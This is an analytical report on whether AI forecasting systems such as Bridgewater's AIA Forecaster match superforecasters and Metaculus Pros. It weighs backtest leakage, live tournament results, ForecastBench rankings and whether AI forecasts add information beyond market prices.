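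On the 76 market questions, the superforecasters scored slightly better than the AI, at 0.0740 to 0.0753. The AI's score seems to depend on access to the market price, since it matches the 0.075 that agentic search scored with the price, not the 0.085 it scored without it. Without the price, the AI would trail the superforecasters by 0.011 on these questions, and its score with equal weighting would be about 0.099, worse than theirs.

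Using the market price is reasonable, because human forecasters can often look it up too. The AI also did more than copy the price, since the price alone scored about 0.096. But a forecaster that needs a market price will be less useful on questions that nobody is trading.

On MarketLiquid, the market's score beat the AI's by 0.015. The team took five forecast dates from each of 322 markets, giving 1,610 forecasts, but the five forecasts on each market share one outcome. The effective sample is therefore closer to 322, which makes the market's lead less certain than the p-value of 0.06 suggests.

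The team then looked for the blend of AI forecast and market price that best fitted the outcomes. The best blend gave the AI forecast a third of the weight and scored 0.106, against 0.111 for the market price alone. This may matter more to an investment firm than matching superforecasters, because it suggests that the AI forecasts contain information the price doesn't yet reflect. This result is also the most exposed to leakage, since any leaked fact would be information that the market didn't have.

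When the team repeated the exercise on ForecastBench's market questions, the AI received 87% of the weight, and the blend did no better than the AI alone. The team concluded that the price added nothing. If these were the forecasts that had already used the price, as the scores imply, this result is expected and is little evidence of whether prices are useful.

### The live check

On seven nights in August 2025, Bridgewater's team also ran the system on open markets, with prices hidden from it. Nobody knew the outcomes yet, so leakage was impossible. On the 64 markets that had closed by 26 August, the AIA Forecaster scored 0.1002 and the market price scored 0.1111.

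This is encouraging, because if leaks had produced the system's backtest results, it should have fallen behind the market once the leaks were gone. But if the gap between the two varied from market to market with a standard deviation of 0.2, the average over 64 markets would have a standard error of 0.025, more than twice the observed lead. The team says the sample is too small to show which forecasts better. No superforecasters took part, and the test could include only markets that closed within days.

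For markets that were still open, the team measured how close the forecasts were to the market price. The average squared difference was 0.052 with search and 0.091 without it. This confirms that search brings the AI closer to informed opinion, but not that the AI is accurate, since a forecaster who was right when the market was wrong would score badly. Even with search, the AI was typically about 23 percentage points away from the price.

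### What outsiders can check

ForecastBench publishes its questions, outcomes and human forecasts, so anyone can recompute the superforecasters' score, with or without scaling. Bridgewater's paper includes the judge's instructions, the audit counts and the rules for choosing MarketLiquid's questions. Readers can see the errors in the leakage estimate only because the team published the audit counts.

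Outsiders still cannot rerun the system, because it relies on unnamed search providers and a private news collection. The paper also doesn't name the market platform behind MarketLiquid. Even if outsiders had full access, a new backtest would face the same doubts about leakage. Running the system in a public live tournament would be more informative, and would not require Bridgewater to reveal how it works.

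Metaculus reached a similar view in 2026. It considered Bridgewater's the most rigorous of the claims that AI had matched superforecasters, but not conclusive, because the main result was a backtest and the live sample was small. It encouraged further testing in live tournaments.

Measured against the faults that critics found in 2024, the evaluation did as follows:

| Fault | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
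| Later information in search results | Reduced | The team blocked pages and audited results, but about 3% probably still leaked |
| Search rankings shaped by later events | Remaining | The judge reads text and cannot detect a biased selection |
| Trust in the stated knowledge cutoff | Reduced | Both stated cutoffs precede the questions, but o3 came out after many had resolved |
| Scaling for the AI alone | Avoided | The AI stayed ahead when the team scaled the superforecasters too |
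| Too little data to show equality | Reduced | The sample is much larger, but many forecasts share a question and all share a date |
| Weak human comparison | Reduced | The test used superforecasters, but from one nine-day round |
| No live test | Reduced | The live test covered 64 markets and no superforecasters |

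## How have AI forecasters done on questions whose answers were still unknown?

Bridgewater's live check covered only 64 markets. Metaculus and the Forecasting Research Institute have run much larger live tests since 2024.

Live tests remove most leakage because the outcomes are still unknown when the bots make their forecasts. Training data cannot contain the answers, as the research group Epoch AI notes of ForecastBench, and neither search results nor their ranking can reveal them. A bot can still copy a market price or other people's forecasts if it can see them. Another limitation is that nobody can rerun a live test under the same conditions, because the web keeps changing.

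### How Metaculus compares bots with professionals

Metaculus began its AI Benchmarking tournaments in the third quarter of 2024 and renamed the series FutureEval in February 2026. In the spring 2026 tournament, a new question opened to bots every two hours and closed after an hour and a half. Ten Pro Forecasters, whom Metaculus chose for their record on the platform and their clear explanations, answered about a third of these questions. They had three days per question, and could discuss it and see one another's forecasts. Metaculus hid their forecasts from the bots.

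The main comparison is between a team of bots and a team of Pros. On a yes-or-no question, each team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts. Since early 2025, the bot team has consisted of the ten bots with the highest total scores on questions that the Pros did not answer, so a bot cannot get onto the team through luck on questions that both teams answered.

The bot team's head-to-head score on a question is

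$$100\,\ln\frac{p_{\text{bots}}}{p_{\text{Pros}}}$$

where each $p$ is the probability that the team gave to what actually happened. Zero is a tie, and a negative score means that the Pros did better. If the bots forecast 70% and the Pros 80%, the bots score −13 if the event happens and +41 if it does not. The peer score, which Metaculus uses to rank individual bots, makes the same kind of comparison with all the other participants, so the scores on each question add up to zero.

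| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1, calculated from the p-value |

The bots would score −20 if they gave an outcome 57% when the Pros gave it 70%, and −1.25 if they gave it 69%.

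The bots appear to have fallen further behind over the first four seasons, but the intervals overlap so much that Metaculus could not identify a trend. Individual bots were probably improving, since a simple bot running GPT-4o fell from fourth place in the first tournament to 82nd out of 96 in the fourth as competitors adopted better models. But Metaculus added numeric and multiple-choice questions in early 2025, which the bots handled badly, and the Pros had had time to learn to work as a team. In the second quarter of 2025, every Pro beat every bot.

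### The gap nearly closes

Metaculus's series has no comparison with Pros for the second half of 2025. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reported the next result, from the spring tournament, on 2 September 2026. In that tournament, 173 bots competed on 297 scored questions, on subjects from Tesla's quarterly deliveries to whether OpenAI would file to go public. On the 99 questions that the Pros also answered, their lead of 1.25 points was not statistically significant (p = 0.247).

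The Pros did better on 64% of those questions. If each team had an even chance of winning each question, a share that high would occur less than 1% of the time. But when the bots won, they often won by more, which brought the average close to a tie. This may be because the Pros made bolder forecasts, which bring many small gains and a few large losses under this scoring rule.

In Metaculus's breakdown by question type, the bots trailed the Pro team by 2.5 points on yes-or-no questions, the kind in Bridgewater's tests, and led by 3.5 on numeric ones, though these samples are small. The bot team combined systems from several makers, so the best single bot's score of −4.5 against the Pro team is more relevant for judging a single system like the AIA Forecaster.

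*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December 2026, reported a Pro lead of 0.26 points, with a p-value of 0.935. This is the closest result so far, but its confidence interval is wider than the spring one, so a real difference in either direction is harder to rule out. Four Pros outranked every bot, and Pros took six of the top ten individual places, down from nine in spring. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.1, so near-parity holds only for the best bots.

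Humans and bots also compete individually in the Metaculus Cup, which has about fifty questions a season, few enough that luck strongly affects who finishes first. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reported in July 2026 that humans had taken the top two places in the spring Cup and a bot from the company Preseen had come third. De Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) reported that bots held five of the top ten places in the summer Cup by late August. De Neufville, a forecaster who works with Preseen, had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best humans.

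### ForecastBench's live rankings

ForecastBench continued to test AI systems on new questions after the July 2024 round that Bridgewater used for its backtest. In October 2025, a month before Bridgewater's report, superforecasters led its rankings with a difficulty-adjusted Brier score of 0.081 (lower is better). The best model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101. Based on how fast models were improving, the institute projected that AI would catch up in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

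In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi AI's system led, with a p-value of 0.41 in a test of whether it was as accurate as the superforecasters. The p-values were 0.16 and 0.15 for xAI's two systems and 0.14 for Google DeepMind's. Cassi's was also the first named system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. In preliminary results, 17 entries ranked above them on questions based on regularly updated data.

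The superforecasters had made no new forecasts, so the institute had to compare scores on different questions. For market questions, it subtracts the market's Brier score from the forecaster's. On the 57 market questions from July 2024 that have resolved, the superforecasters scored 0.0830 and the market 0.1003, for an adjusted score of −0.0173. Cassi's adjusted score, on much newer questions, was −0.0220.

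This method treats a lead over the market in 2024 as equal to the same lead in 2026. The comparison is unfair to Cassi if markets have become more accurate since 2024, and favours Cassi if markets are easier to beat on the newer questions. The institute acknowledges that the extrapolation becomes less reliable with time, that the results may change as more questions resolve, and that the evidence fits parity better than an AI lead.

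The institute planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, but no results appear to be public as of early December. On 19 November, after recently speaking to people at the institute, Alexander (2026) still cited the July finding in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. Alexander also reported that, in the institute's tests about a year earlier, AI had done significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Experts at the institute thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on such questions.

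AI forecasters can also match humans and still be wrong when both make the same mistake. Alexander reports that in summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem, one of a famous set of math problems, by the end of the year. Alexander lists this among cases where both underestimated AI progress.

### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment responded to the July announcement by pointing out that improving AI systems were competing with a human result from two years earlier. Its chief executive, Warren Hatch, added that the institute had confirmed that the newer systems and the superforecasters had not answered any of the same questions. In *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, Hatch calls for a contest in which both answer the same questions at the same time. He invited the leading AI companies to take part but reported no response.

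Good Judgment also objected that many market questions are really about data, such as whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup or whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. A client can learn little from such questions about how well an AI would judge a diplomatic crisis. In Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, a survey respondent noted that with enough AI attempts, one will eventually beat the human score by chance.

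Besides selling superforecasters' predictions, Good Judgment owns the trademark "Superforecaster" and is building its own AI forecasting tools, so it may also want others to judge forecasters by its standard. Hatch insists, for example, that Metaculus Pros are not superforecasters. But the institute itself concedes the central objection about old human forecasts, so readers don't have to trust Good Judgment on that point.

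Some of Good Judgment's other evidence is weaker. In July it cited Metaculus's statement that Pros had led every comparison "by a large margin", which the spring results have since made out of date. It also cited a *Financial Times* test in which an AI only matched the market, but that was a backtest covering only US interest-rate decisions.

### Do forecasters improve on the market price?

Good Judgment's last objection was that AI systems might be copying market prices. ForecastBench gives forecasters a price from ten days before their forecast is due, and GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. The superforecasters had prices too, and one wrote that a market price of 36% seemed about right. The comparison should therefore be about how much each forecaster adds to the information in the price.

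In August, Dominus (2026) compared forecasters with the market in *The Copier Line*, using 423,396 resolved market forecasts. Of the 527 entries with enough data, including the superforecasters, 442 did significantly worse than the market. None did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. Without the correction, only Cassi's system (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters (p = 0.017) did significantly better.

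Dominus argues that these two results need no correction because other people had singled out both forecasters before the analysis. That is reasonable for the superforecasters, who were ForecastBench's human standard from the start. It is less convincing for Cassi, because the institute singled out its system for leading a ranking based on much of the same data. The system may have led partly through luck, and the same luck would make its p-value lower than it should be.

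For the count of 442, Dominus says forecasts were compared with the price that forecasters saw, but the scores come from ForecastBench's formula, which uses the newer price on the day the forecast was due. Where both prices are known, the newer one was more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.077 against 0.084 for the older one. About 75% of the 273 entries on the leaderboard did no better than they would have by copying the older price. The newer price is still a fair test for systems that can look it up.

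Copying the market price can explain much of the performance of simpler systems. The institute runs its own basic models with and without the price and scores them on an index from 0 to 100, where higher is better and a constant forecast of 50% scores 50. The models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Copying the price exactly would have scored 70.9, so departing from it made the models' forecasts worse.

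Vaticinus Research (2026), in *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price*, reached a similar conclusion from 25 ForecastBench rounds. It found that larger models did not add more information, while superforecasters added far more than the models did. Bridgewater, by contrast, found that its AI forecasts deserved a third of the weight in a blend with market prices. If general-purpose models add almost nothing in live tests, then the extra information in Bridgewater's forecasts came either from its search and combination methods or from leakage.

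### FutureSearch's own record

FutureSearch, which warned about backtests in its critique of the 2024 claims, has since published results for its own forecasters. Its bot forecast live questions in the spring 2026 Metaculus tournament but answered only 51 of the 297. It finished 41st because the ranking adds up scores over all questions. Its average score would have put it in the top five, but Metaculus notes that a bot with so few forecasts may have been lucky.

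FutureSearch's larger test is a backtest on BTF-3, a set of 2,386 resolved questions that its agents researched using a stored copy of the web. Its best system came first, scoring 0.116 on all questions and 0.112 on the yes-or-no ones. The stored copy keeps out later page updates but not outcomes that a model learned in training. FutureSearch also wrote and ran the test itself.

There is much less evidence for the claims about investment returns. An Astral Codex Ten post reports that FutureSearch claims to beat the stock market, and that an unnamed startup founder put the lead at 25% with a portfolio designed not to depend on the market's overall direction. Another founder, from Preseen, described turning $35 into $2 million on the prediction market Kalshi in seven months. The post gives no audited accounts or measures of risk for either claim. Even if the profits are real, they would not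 show that the AI forecasts better than top humans, because a bot can check hundreds of markets a week and profit from small errors that a person would not have time to find.

### What this means for Bridgewater's claim

There is no public sign that Bridgewater has entered the AIA Forecaster in any of these tests. Its name does not appear among the leading bots Metaculus lists or the systems the institute names, although ForecastBench accepts anonymous entries. Bridgewater ran a contest with Metaculus from January to March 2026, but Metaculus' *Bridgewater Contest* describes it as a competition for human forecasters, with $30,000 in prizes and possible jobs at the firm.

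When Bridgewater published its backtest in November 2025, humans were still ahead in the latest live results. Superforecasters led on ForecastBench, and in late October Metaculus had reported the Pros' 20-point win over a team of ten bots, which narrowed to 15 points on yes-or-no questions alone. At least three of the bots used o3, the model inside the AIA Forecaster, and two of those used no other model. However, those two used a simple prompt and a single search, unlike the AIA Forecaster. The Pros may also have been harder to beat than the superforecasters of July 2024, because they had two days for each question and experience as a team.

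The 2026 results make Bridgewater's claim more plausible, because systems with a similar design have now come close to the best humans on questions whose answers were still unknown. Cassi's system, for example, also searches for current news, combines several models' forecasts and has another model analyse their reasoning. But most of the leading bots used newer models than Bridgewater's system did. In Metaculus's spring survey, the ten respondents from outside Metaculus with the highest-placed bots all reported using GPT-5.2 or a later model.

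Better models may not account for all of the progress. In the same tournament, Metaculus ran 65 bots with the same prompt but different models or search tools. The one using o3 came fourth among them, with an average peer score of 8.5. The best scored 11.3, but their confidence intervals overlapped. For the first time in the series, none of these simple bots reached the top ten of the full tournament. The bots that beat them had more elaborate systems for searching for information and combining forecasts. Bridgewater had already built a system of this kind around o3 in 2025.
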